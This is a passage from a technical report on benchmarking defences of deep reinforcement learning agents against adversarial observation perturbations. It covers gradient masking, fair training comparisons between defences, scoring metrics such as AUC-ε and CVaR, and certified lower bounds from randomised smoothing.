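Three of these settings attack half of the frames, and attacking the first half did the most damage. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, because a false image early on can distort its internal state for a long time. But an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls over in the first half also earns less reward in the second. Clearing the agent's internal state when the attack stops would help separate the two explanations.

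When the attacker altered only every fourth frame, the agents did almost as well as they did with random noise, apparently because the unaltered frames in between correct the internal state. But as with the moving average, the attacker chose each perturbation for its effect on the current frame. Perturbations whose effect on the internal state lasts for four frames would work better, so these results may overstate how well the agents tolerate infrequent attacks.

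For input filters, Zhang, Tan and colleagues measure how much of the lost return a filter restores:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{oblivious}} - \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{adaptive}}$$

Suppose an agent earns a return of 900 without an attack and 300 under one. If a filter raises the attacked return to 600, the filter's recovery is 300/600 = 0.5. If an adaptive attack then reduces the return to 360, recovery falls to 0.1 and the gap is 0.4.

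They tested JPEG compression, a median filter and added Gaussian noise on eight tasks, and published the recovery scores as charts. Under oblivious attacks, JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most, while noise recovered little and sometimes made the return worse. Adaptive attacks reduced recovery most for JPEG compression and the median filter. Recovery was highest for a robot arm that slides a plate and lowest for balancing a pole on a cart, possibly because filtering blurs the thin pole. For Dreamer-Pro, the average recovery was negative, meaning that the filters did more harm than good.

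The gap alone can't rank defences. A filter that does nothing has a gap of zero, and the gap for Gaussian noise is small mainly because the noise helped little in the first place. Recovery under adaptive attack is more useful, but it becomes unstable when an attack does little damage. If the return is 900 without an attack, 890 with one and 870 with the filter added, the recovery is −2, and one such value can dominate an average over many settings. Papers should therefore report the returns alongside the recovery.

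### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on ε doesn't succeed every time.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

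*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives examples from image classification. The accuracy of one classifier, trained on FGSM attacks with ε = 16/255, rose with the size of the attack, from 71 per cent on ordinary images to 77 per cent under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5 per cent at 16/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Another classifier still labelled 4 per cent of images correctly when PGD had no limit, although such an attacker could turn every image grey.

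Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree, which a list of yes-or-no signs can't measure. A third classifier, Feature Scatter, had 67.5 per cent accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 67 per cent under a black-box attack, so comparing the two showed almost no sign of masking. Its accuracy fell to 39 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

A defence can also pass the whole list and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during training. This defence shows none of the five signs. Under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained classifier was 50.9 per cent accurate without the noise and 60.6 per cent accurate with it. When the attack averaged its gradients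 over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5 per cent, so adding the noise had made the classifier less robust. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that had used the list to rule out masking. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the test, and warn that even this may not catch every case.

### Why the signs are less reliable for agents

In image classification, the loss that an attack maximises is closely tied to the score, because a high enough loss means a wrong label. For an agent, a higher loss at one step need not mean a lower return. Suppose a version of the lander has a continuous throttle that should be at 0.5 during descent, and the attack's loss is the squared change in throttle. FGSM lowers the throttle to 0.1, for a loss of 0.16, and the lander crashes. PGD raises it to 1.0, for a loss of 0.25, but the lander only slows down too early and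 wastes fuel. FGSM lowers the return more even though PGD reaches a higher loss, so someone who applied the first warning sign to the returns would wrongly suspect masking.

ARB4WM's results show a loose connection between how much an attack changes the policy's action distribution and how much damage it does. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, the attack that maximises this change was the most damaging in only 12. Lowering the estimated value was the most damaging in 32, and making the policy less decisive in 28.

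The second sign has a similar problem. A black-box learned adversary, unlike PGD, plans ahead, so it can do more damage even when the agent's gradients are useful. Perturbations computed on another agent make a fairer black-box test, but their strength depends on which agent they were computed on. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the other agents' scores by about 0.76 of the maximum, while those from Dreamer lowered them by about 0.55.

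Masking is easier to diagnose on single decisions, where the evaluator can judge an attack by the loss it was meant to raise. The evaluator records perhaps 1,000 observations from ordinary episodes, along with the contents of any filter or memory, and runs each attack on them with the same loss. An attack that does worse at a larger ε is also a sign of masking. The scoring rule from the previous section would hide this, because it lets results at a smaller ε count at a larger one, so the evaluator should also plot the raw returns.

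| Sign | Why the return can mislead | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| One-step beats iterative | A larger change of action may do less harm | PGD reaches at least as high a loss as FGSM on almost every recorded observation |
| Black-box beats white-box | A learned adversary plans ahead | With the same loss, gradient search does at least as well as a search without gradients |
| Unlimited ε doesn't defeat the agent | Return has no natural zero | The attack lowers the return at least as far as sending one fixed observation for the whole episode |
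| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | One bad action may not affect the return | The best of 100,000 random perturbations has a lower loss than PGD |
| Larger ε does no more damage | A larger perturbation may cause a less harmful action | The highest loss found rises with ε |

If a defended agent fails one of these checks, the attack needs improving before its result can be trusted. An agent that passes them all may still be masking its gradients, as parametric noise injection did. SA-RL can learn even when gradients are useless, so every defence should also be tested against at least one adversary of this kind, trained against the whole defended agent.

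## Training the compared agents under equal conditions

A policy trained with a defence can differ from the policies it is compared with in many ways besides the defence. It may have a better learning algorithm, a network with memory, more training or more careful tuning. Any of these can raise the return under attack, and readers will probably credit the defence for the improvement.

Implementation differences complicated comparisons between reinforcement learning algorithms before research on robust agents began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) found that different implementations of the same algorithm could earn quite different returns on the same task. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over the older algorithm TRPO to details of the code.

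Published results for defences disagree in a similar way. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the defence WocaR. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) later retested it alongside older defences. The table shows returns on Ant under PA-AD, the attack with a director and an actor, at ε = 0.15.

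| Defence | Liang and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | −1,296 | 3,273 | 2,355 |
| ATLA-PPO | 220 | 2,408 | not tested |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,986 | 2,726 | not tested |
| RADIAL-PPO, which penalises provable bounds on the damage | 1,544 | not tested | 3,261 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,164 | 896 | 1,830 |

WocaR beats SA-PPO by 4,460 points in the first column and loses to it by 2,377 and 525 in the other two. A weaker attacker in the later papers could explain why SA-PPO did better, but not why WocaR did worse. The trained agents probably differ between papers, although uneven tuning of the attackers may have contributed. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues found WocaR the most robust of the PPO defences, so their version was not generally weak.

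### The algorithm and network under the defence

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which learns from data its current policy just collected and then discards it. SAC is off-policy, storing past steps and learning from each many times. Alternating training, as in ATLA, is a poor fit for SAC because the adversary needs a fixed victim to learn from and SAC changes its policy constantly.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training an adversary by reinforcement learning. Because the adversary's aim is the reverse of the agent's, the agent's own value estimates can guide both. Let $V(s,\tilde s)$ be the value, in the true state $s$, of acting on the false observation $\tilde s$. The adversary minimises this value but pays a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for departing from uniform noise $p$ within the budget. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the departure, the best adversary is

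$$\nu(\tilde s \mid s) = \frac{p(\tilde s \mid s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large $\alpha$ gives almost random noise, and a small one concentrates on the most harmful observations. One version of the defence, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, uses PGD to find a harmful observation, sends it with a fixed probability and sends uniform noise the rest of the time.

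The next table gives each agent's lowest return under any attack in their tests. Robust-SAC is SAC with the penalty of SA-PPO.

| Task | PPO, undefended | Best defended PPO | SAC, undefended | Robust-SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −128 | 3,504 | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 871 | 1,806 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 540 | 3,791 | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
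| Ant | −404 | 3,196 | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

On Hopper, VALT-EPS beats the best defended PPO agent by 1,406 points, but undefended SAC beats that same PPO agent by 1,173, so about 83 per cent of the apparent advantage comes from the base algorithm. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, undefended SAC scores about zero, so nearly all of VALT's score comes from the defence. On Ant, the best defended PPO agent beats both VALT versions, but it trained for 10 million steps and they trained for 3 million.

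A benchmark can control for differences between base algorithms by including an undefended agent for each one and comparing each defence with the undefended agent it builds on. Ideally, each defence would also be tested with every algorithm, but some combinations may not work. Nakanishi and colleagues tried to combine WocaR with SAC and could not get consistent results on their four tasks. If a defence works with only one algorithm, its results apply only to that combination.

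Changing the algorithm can also change which attacks can be used. VALT-SOFT's lowest return on Ant came from an attack on SAC's own action values, which PPO doesn't have. Without that attack, its lowest return would be 3,088, still slightly below the best PPO defence's 3,196.

A recurrent network gives an agent memory, which can help it notice false observations even if its training included no defence. Liang and colleagues say that their undefended PPO agent has an ordinary network without memory and that their tuned ATLA-PPO agent has a recurrent one. They also write that WocaR uses the same recurrent structure as undefended PPO, which contradicts their description of that agent. Liu and colleagues, whose defence PROTECTED switches between several policies, use recurrent networks on Ant and HalfCheetah but not on the other two tasks. Including an undefended recurrent agent in the comparison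 would show how much memory alone helps. If memory alone raises the return under attack by 1,000 points, a recurrent defence should be credited only with its gain beyond that.

### Environment steps and hours

ATLA and PA-ATLA train an adversary alongside the agent, which takes extra steps in the environment. WocaR estimates the worst-case value directly from the steps the agent has taken anyway. For each next state $s'$, it works out the set $\mathcal{A}(s')$ of actions that an attacker could cause by changing the observation within ε. It then trains a second value network, $\underline{Q}$, towards the target

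$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a)$$

This is the usual target for an action value, except that the attacker picks the next action from those it can make the agent take. For example, if a false tilt reading could make the lander fire either side engine but not the main one, the target uses the value of firing the worse side engine.

Computing $\mathcal{A}(s')$ exactly is impractical for a neural network, so WocaR uses convex relaxation, which proves upper and lower limits on the network's output over all permitted observations. These limits may include actions that no attack can cause, so in theory any error makes the estimate too low. The policy learns to prefer actions with high $\underline{Q}$ as well as high ordinary value. WocaR also adds SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action, with more weight in states where a bad action does more harm.

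Liang and colleagues say in their description of the method that the limits come from convex relaxation, but in their list of settings they say the limits come from PGD. This matters for reimplementation because PGD finds only some of the reachable actions, so the estimate could be too high and the theoretical guarantee would no longer hold.

The method saves environment steps but needs additional computation. Finding the worst action takes 50 gradient steps per batch, about 18 per cent of the training time. Liang and colleagues report these costs on one type of graphics card:

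| Cost | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on Hopper | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Hours on Ant | 8.9 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Million steps on Hopper | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Million steps on Ant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

Their text gives different figures for Ant, 4 hours for WocaR and at least 7 for the ATLA methods. The ratio is similar, but the figures are too inconsistent for planning a computing budget. The reported step counts also differ. Nakanishi and colleagues list 10 million steps on Hopper and 20 million on Ant for the two ATLA methods, exactly twice the numbers above. Perhaps only one of the counts includes the adversary's steps. A benchmark should count every step that any learner takes, including adversaries and discarded policies.

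Training agents for equal numbers of steps is harder to justify when one learner is off-policy. The SAC agents trained for 0.5 million steps on Hopper, while WocaR had 2 million and undefended PPO had 5 million. Stopping PPO at 0.5 million would mostly measure how slowly it learns. Training SAC for 5 million steps would take far more gradient updates, because SAC reuses its data. On a real robot, each step takes time and causes wear, so the number of steps is the natural quantity to hold equal. In a fast simulator, equal training time on the same hardware makes more sense. Reporting the return under attack against both steps and training time lets readers weigh the two for their own setting.

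### Tuning, the choice of agent and the training ε

Tuning can favour a new defence because its inventors usually know it best. Liang and colleagues tried five values of the penalty weight for SA-PPO and used published settings for RADIAL-PPO. For their own defence, WocaR, they ran a grid search and chose the schedule for the worst-case weight by task. The weight rises linearly to 0.8 on three tasks and exponentially to 0.5 on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues also adapted their method to the task, collecting all training data with false observations on HalfCheetah. Doing the same on Ant made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic, and training broke down. An even mix of data collected with and without false observations generally worked well.

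Such tuning choices are reasonable, but every defence should get the same number of trials, and the evaluator should judge those trials using attacks and episodes that are not in the final test. Otherwise the tuning may fit the defence to the particular adversaries it is later tested against. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, also help show where a defence's advantage comes from. Adding WocaR's weighting of important states to SA-PPO made SA-PPO more robust too, so part of WocaR's advantage comes from a component that other defences could adopt.

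The choice of which trained agent to report can reverse the ranking of two defences. Liu and colleagues compared the median and the best of 21 trained agents on Hopper under PA-AD. The median agent scored 2,896 for PROTECTED and 2,579 for WocaR, but the best agent scored 3,057 for PROTECTED and 3,284 for WocaR. A paper that reported its own best agent and its competitor's median would exaggerate the difference. The median is a sensible choice if the evaluator selects it the same way for every defence.

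Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of an agent saved during one training run, raises the same problem. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, ATLA-PPO trained for 2 million steps had a clean return of 2,664 and a lowest return under attack of 1,544. With 5 million steps, the clean return rose to 3,842 but the lowest return under attack fell to 1,224. These averages can't prove that longer training caused the fall, but they show why a checkpoint chosen by clean return may not be the most robust. The evaluator should decide in advance how to choose checkpoints, for instance by using the last one for every agent.

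A defence also has an advantage if its training ε matches the test ε, as Schott and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah showed. In Liu and colleagues' tests with random noise, PROTECTED usually lost return more slowly than WocaR and PA-ATLA as ε grew, but on Hopper the three were nearly identical at large ε. It is fairest to train all defences at one ε, in the same units, and test them at several. If the training ε can be tuned, that tuning should count towards each defence's trials.

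### Environment versions and copied results

The version of the environment affects both clean and attacked returns. Without a defence or an attack, PPO's return on HalfCheetah is 7,117 in Liang and colleagues' paper, 5,917 in Nakanishi and colleagues' and 5,048 in Li and colleagues'. Environment versions, code, training length and chance could all contribute to these differences. If the undefended agents differ by 2,000 points, the difference between two papers' attacked returns is weak evidence about their defences.

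Copied results hide such differences because a reader who finds the same number in three papers may mistake it for three separate measurements. Sun, Zheng and colleagues report 72 returns in their table of SA-PPO, ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO under five attacks. Liang and colleagues, the same four researchers, write that they reproduced the results of the two ATLA methods, but 71 of their 72 corresponding returns are identical. Liu and colleagues then give the same returns and standard deviations for the ATLA methods and WocaR, although they say they used the original authors' trained models. Fifty new episodes would almost certainly have changed some digits.

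An error can spread in the same way. On Walker2d under PA-AD, Liu and colleagues list PROTECTED's median as 5,803 ± 857 in their main results but 4,239 ± 295 in an appendix. They give the second figure for the best WocaR agent too, so it is probably a copying error.

To keep training conditions equal, the evaluator can retrain the older defences with the same environment and code. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each defence using the official implementations and reported the median. If retraining takes too much compute, the evaluator can download trained agents, check that their clean returns match the published ones, and attack them again. Results copied from other papers should go in a separate column with their source.

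### A defence that keeps learning during the test

PROTECTED raises a different fairness question because it learns from the test episodes. Before the test, it trains five policies one after another. Each new policy trains together with an attacker chosen so that the policy beats the earlier ones by as much as possible. Each of the five policies should then be the best choice against some kind of attack.

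During the test, the defence draws policy $\pi$ for episode $t$ with probability $\omega_t(\pi)$ and updates these probabilities from the returns:

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{i \le t} \hat R_i(\pi)\Big), \qquad \hat R_i(\pi) = \begin{cases} R_i/\omega_i(\pi) & \text{if } \pi \text{ played episode } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Dividing by the probability $\omega_i(\pi)$ compensates for how rarely some policies are selected.

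Liu and colleagues found that the defence identified its best policy within 800 episodes. With the usual limit of 1,000 steps per episode, that is up to 800,000 steps against the actual attacker, or 40 per cent of the steps in WocaR's whole training on Hopper. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. For $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss compared with always playing the best policy in the set is at most $2H\sqrt{K \ln K / T}$. With five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is 20 per cent of the highest possible return.

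Training also takes longer. The first policy trains for 5 million steps on Ant and each later one for half as many, for a total of 15 million, twice WocaR's. On the other three tasks, the total is 7.5 million steps, against WocaR's 2 million. Liu and colleagues report a running time about twice that of PA-ATLA or WocaR.

On Ant, PROTECTED had the highest return under every reported attack. Under PA-AD, for example, its return was 4,312, compared with 3,164 for WocaR. This advantage might come from PROTECTED's set of complementary policies, or simply from having five chances to find a good policy. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can train five WocaR agents from different seeds and choose among them with the same rule PROTECTED uses. This could close much of the gap, because WocaR's best agents on Hopper were far better than its median agent.

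The score should also include every test episode from the first, because a lander's crashes count as failures even while its defence is learning. Results after adaptation belong in a separate column. To adapt, the defence needs its true return after each episode, which may not be available in a real system under attack, and an attacker may change strategy once the defence has settled on a policy. Liu and colleagues tested one such change by switching PA-AD on and off at intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes, and PROTECTED's average return stayed above that of the two fixed defences.

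### Why clean and attacked return belong on one plot

Most defences have a setting that trades clean return for return under attack. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR with 40 worst-case weights on three tasks. As the weight rose, the lowest return under attack improved and the clean return declined. If a benchmark compares only one agent per defence, readers can therefore mistake a difference in this setting for a better method.

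Li and colleagues show how severe the exchange can be. They trained PPO directly against the strongest adversary they could compute, a method they call ARPO. Their own defence, BAR-PPO, uses an adversary that changes the agent's action as much as possible and combines this with ordinary training. The results on Ant were:

| Agent | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,381 | −3,107 | 158% |
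| SA-PPO | 5,367 | 2,355 | 56% |
| BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 2,825 | 44% |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,358 | 2,364 | 46% |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,069 | 1,830 | 55% |
| ARPO | 1,709 | 1,648 | 4% |

ARPO gets less reward than every other defended agent, both with and without an attack. It is by far the most robust when measured by percentage loss, but this is because its reward is low even without an attack.

A plot of clean return against attacked return shows the trade-off between them. BAR-PPO beats RADIAL-PPO, WocaR and ARPO on both. SA-PPO scores 343 points more than BAR-PPO without an attack and 470 fewer under the worst attack. If every episode is either clean or under the worst attack, BAR-PPO has the higher average return only when more than 42 per cent of episodes are attacked. Even if attacks are rarer, a user who must guard against a single disastrous episode may prefer BAR-PPO. Plotting several settings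 of each defence, joined by a line, would show whether one method is better across the whole range.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between performance with and without an attack is unavoidable. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, described at the start of the report, no policy does well in both conditions. Li and colleagues assume that permitted false observations never change which action is best, so one policy is optimal with and without an attack. They attribute the trade-off to training, where the strongest adversary creates many poor solutions that small improvements can't escape. In their two-state example, about a third of starting policies got stuck in such a solution. Their assumption about false observations is plausible for a small ε but fails once two states that need different actions can produce the same observation.

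### Equal budget, or each method at its best

An evaluator can give every defence the same training budget or train each until it stops improving. Liang and colleagues did something close to both. The table shows PA-ATLA-PPO's lowest return under attack after training for its usual number of steps and for the smaller number used by WocaR.

| Task | WocaR-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO, usual steps | PA-ATLA-PPO, WocaR's steps |
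|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 3,840 | 3,085 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,529 | 1,458 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 2,248 | 1,987 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 2,986 | 1,765 |

On Ant, WocaR leads PA-ATLA by 1,399 points when both train for the same number of steps, but by only 178 when PA-ATLA trains for its usual 10 million. The larger lead supports the claim that WocaR trains more efficiently, but the smaller one is weak evidence that it eventually produces a more robust agent. PA-ATLA gained over 1,200 points between 7.5 and 10 million steps, so its score may still have been rising when training stopped.

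An equal-budget design can show that one defence gives a higher attacked return at a stated training budget. It can't show which defence would do better with more training, and the choice of budget may determine which ranks first. Here the common budget was the one that suited WocaR. Testing at three or four budgets reduces this problem, but it requires training new adversaries for each checkpoint, which quickly adds up to a lot of compute.

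Training each method to its best shows what a user with ample resources can achieve. This design needs equal tuning effort for each method and a stopping rule, such as no gain in return under attack over the last quarter of training. The results should include the computation used to train each agent, because a defence that scores 50 points higher after five times the computation may be a poor choice. Neither design isolates the effect of the defence if the base algorithms or networks differ, so both still need undefended agents for comparison.

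| Condition | What to match | What to disclose if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | Same algorithm and code | Undefended agent for each algorithm, and the gain over it |
| Network | Same size and memory | Undefended agent with each network |
| Environment steps | Same total, including adversaries and discarded policies | Steps taken by each learner; attacked return at several budgets |
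| Computing time | Same hours on the same hardware | Hours, hardware and number of parallel environments |
| Tuning | Same number of trials, with separate tuning attacks | Settings tried, settings chosen for each task and who chose them |
| Environment | Same version, reward and episode limit | Version numbers and undefended clean returns |
| Agent and checkpoint | Same selection rule, fixed in advance | Number of agents trained; median and best |
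| Training ε | Same value, units and schedule | Training ε beside every test ε |
| Learning during the test | None, or the same episodes and feedback for all | Return from the first episode, and separately after adaptation |
| Older defences | Retrained, or at least attacked again | Source of every copied figure |
| Clean and attacked return | Several robustness settings per defence | Both returns for every agent |

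## Scoring, statistical uncertainty and reproducible runs

A benchmark run produces one return for each combination of trained agent, attack, budget and test episode. The evaluator must reduce these returns to a few scores, and two sensible scores can rank the same defences differently. Let $R_{ij}(\varepsilon)$ be the return of trained agent $i$ in episode $j$ at budget $\varepsilon$, with $n$ agents and $m$ episodes per agent.

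| Score | Definition | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked return at one ε | $\bar J(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}(\varepsilon)$ | The ranking may reverse at another budget |
| Worst return over a set of attacks | $\min_k \bar J_k(\varepsilon)$ over the attacks $k$ | Stronger attacks outside the set |
| AUC-ε | $\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \bar J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$, usually divided by $\varepsilon_{\max}\bar J(0)$ | The budget at which the agent fails |
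| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $q$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_{(j)}$, the mean of the $k = qN$ lowest of $N$ returns | It rests on very few episodes |
| Safety violations | Share of episodes with at least one violation | Whether the agent did its task |
| Certified lower bound | A number $L(\varepsilon)$ that no attack within the budget can push the expected return below | How far the true worst case lies above it |

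When several trained agents are evaluated, the worst-case return depends on whether the evaluator averages over agents before or after taking the minimum over attacks. For example, one agent might earn 100 under PGD and 50 under a learned adversary, while another earns 40 and 120. Averaging over agents first gives 70 for PGD and 85 for the learned adversary, so the worst-case return is 70. Taking each agent's minimum first gives 50 and 40, which average 45. An attacker who knows which agent it faces would choose the attack that lowers that agent's return most, so 45 is the better score for a white-box threat model, provided the evaluator retests each chosen attack on fresh episodes.

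### Grid spacing sets the weights in AUC-ε

An evaluator tests only a few budgets, $\varepsilon_0 = 0$ to $\varepsilon_G$, and joins the results by straight lines. The area under those lines is

$$A = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{\bar J(\varepsilon_{g-1}) + \bar J(\varepsilon_g)}{2}\,(\varepsilon_g - \varepsilon_{g-1})$$

Take an invented lander with these returns:

| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
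|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 250 | 240 | 220 | 150 | 50 |
| Weight in the area | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Weight in a plain mean | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The four strips have areas of 1.225, 1.15, 2.775 and 2.5, which add up to 7.65. An agent that kept its clean return of 250 at every budget would have an area of 12.5, so the normalised score is 7.65/12.5 = 0.612. The plain mean of the five returns is 182, or 0.728 of the clean return. The scores differ because the budgets are unevenly spaced and the area gives the most weight to points with wide gaps around them.

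The largest ε tested affects the score just as much. If the evaluator had stopped at ε = 0.025, the same lander would have scored 0.824. A normalised AUC-ε therefore means little without the list of budgets, and scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same list.

The straight lines are also guesses at the return for budgets that nobody tested. Under the worst-over-attacks rule, the return can only fall as ε grows, so the true area for this lander could lie between 5.8 and 9.5, or 0.46 to 0.76 of the clean area. Testing one more budget between 0.025 and 0.05 would narrow this range more than testing another near zero. Publishing the return at each tested ε lets readers recalculate the area with other weights.

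### Rare crashes

A high mean return can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose one lander earns 250 in 95 of 100 episodes and −100 in the other five, when it crashes, while another earns 230 every time. The first has the higher mean, 232.5, but its CVaR at the 5 per cent level (the mean of its worst 5 per cent of returns) is −100, compared with 230 for the second. Mohan and colleagues list CVaR and the worst-percentile return among their library's metrics, but give no formula or level for either. A percentile marks where the tail of bad returns begins, while CVaR also reflects how bad the returns in that tail are.

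CVaR needs many episodes, since at the 5 per cent level it averages only the two worst returns out of 40. If the evaluator pools returns from several trained agents, CVaR also can't distinguish between one training run in twenty producing a lander that always crashes and every lander crashing in one episode out of twenty. A user can find and discard a lander that always crashes before using it, so the evaluator should report CVaR for each agent as well as for the pool.

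Counting safety violations requires defining a violation for each task. The episode termination rate, another of the library's metrics, is a poor substitute in LunarLander because safe landings and crashes both end the episode. A crash count alone can also mislead, because a lander that hovers until the time limit neither crashes nor lands. Reports should therefore give the crash count alongside the share of successful landings.

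A small test with no violations is weak evidence of safety. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 7.1 per cent for the probability of an event that occurred in none of 50 runs. The same interval applies to the crash rate after 50 independent test episodes without a crash.

### Choosing the zero point

Dividing the attacked return by the clean return works badly when returns can be negative or close to zero. Imagine two landers that each lose 100 points under attack. One falls from 270 to 170 and scores 170/270 = 0.63. The other falls from 10 to −90 and scores −9. A common remedy measures both returns from the return of a random policy, $J_{\text{rand}}$:

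$$\frac{J_{\text{attacked}} - J_{\text{rand}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{rand}}}$$

If the random policy earns −200, the good lander scores 370/470 = 0.79 and the poor one 110/210 = 0.52. This removes the absurd −9, but equal losses still give unequal scores because each agent has its own denominator. A shared denominator avoids this. With −200 as 0 and LunarLander's solution threshold of 200 as 1, the good lander falls from 1.175 to 0.925 and the poor one from 0.525 to 0.275, a loss of 0.25 each.

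Scaling scores by reference agents causes problems when those agents' own scores are close together. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses the same scale as RRLS, where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 if it is the better of the two. The paper's method repeatedly finds the most harmful physical parameters and trains a policy for them. Its grid-search version had an average worst-case score of 2.04 over 11 tests. Two of those tests used the Hopper robot, with scores of 6.52 and 4.94. Without them the average is 1.22, and the median of all 11 scores is 1.18. The method still beats M2TD3 on average, but its lead on this scale is much smaller outside Hopper.

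### Guaranteed returns from added noise

The return measured under an attack is only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. A certificate gives a lower bound that no attacker within the stated limits can push the return below.

Many certificates for agents rely on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. Without an attack, the policy's input is a random draw centred on the true state $s$. With an attack, the draw is centred on $s + \delta$. If δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that the policy can rarely react to the difference. The total variation distance between them is

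$$D = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No outcome can become more or less probable by more than $D$. With σ = 0.05 and a perturbation of length 0.02, $D$ is 0.16. A lander that lands safely in 90 per cent of episodes with the noise alone would therefore land safely in at least 74 per cent if the attacker altered one observation by this amount.

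Extending the guarantee to a whole episode requires a theorem. According to Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Kumar and colleagues supplied one in 2021. They showed that any adversary who spreads a budget over the episode, adapting as it goes, can be reduced to one who spends everything on the first number of the first observation. The bound for one altered observation then covers the episode, as long as ε limits the total:

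$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

This limit is much tighter than in most attack benchmarks, where the attacker gets the full ε at every step. An attacker who adds a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.05 at each of 400 steps reaches a total norm of 0.05 × √400 = 1. With σ = 0.05, $D$ is then practically 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the lander fly worse when there is no attack.

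Other certificates cover single decisions. CROP, which Li, Panda and Xiang also summarise, can calculate how far an observation may move before a smoothed policy could change its action. This distance alone doesn't bound the return.

### Risk-sensitive bounds

Earlier certificates mostly bound the expected return. Li, Panda and Xiang instead bound a score that penalises unreliable agents:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

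A negative β lowers the score of an agent whose returns vary. For example, an agent that earns 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.9 and a score of 0.87 at β = −0.6. The bound takes three steps to calculate:

1. Replace the set of outcomes that an attacker could cause by a larger set that is easier to search, namely every distribution of episodes within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. The minimum over a larger set can only be lower, so the bound stays valid but may become loose.
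2. Rewrite the search as an equivalent problem with two unknown numbers, and solve it using a modest sample of noisy episodes without an attacker.
3. Run a larger sample of such episodes and allow a margin for sampling error, so that the bound fails with a probability of at most 1 per cent.

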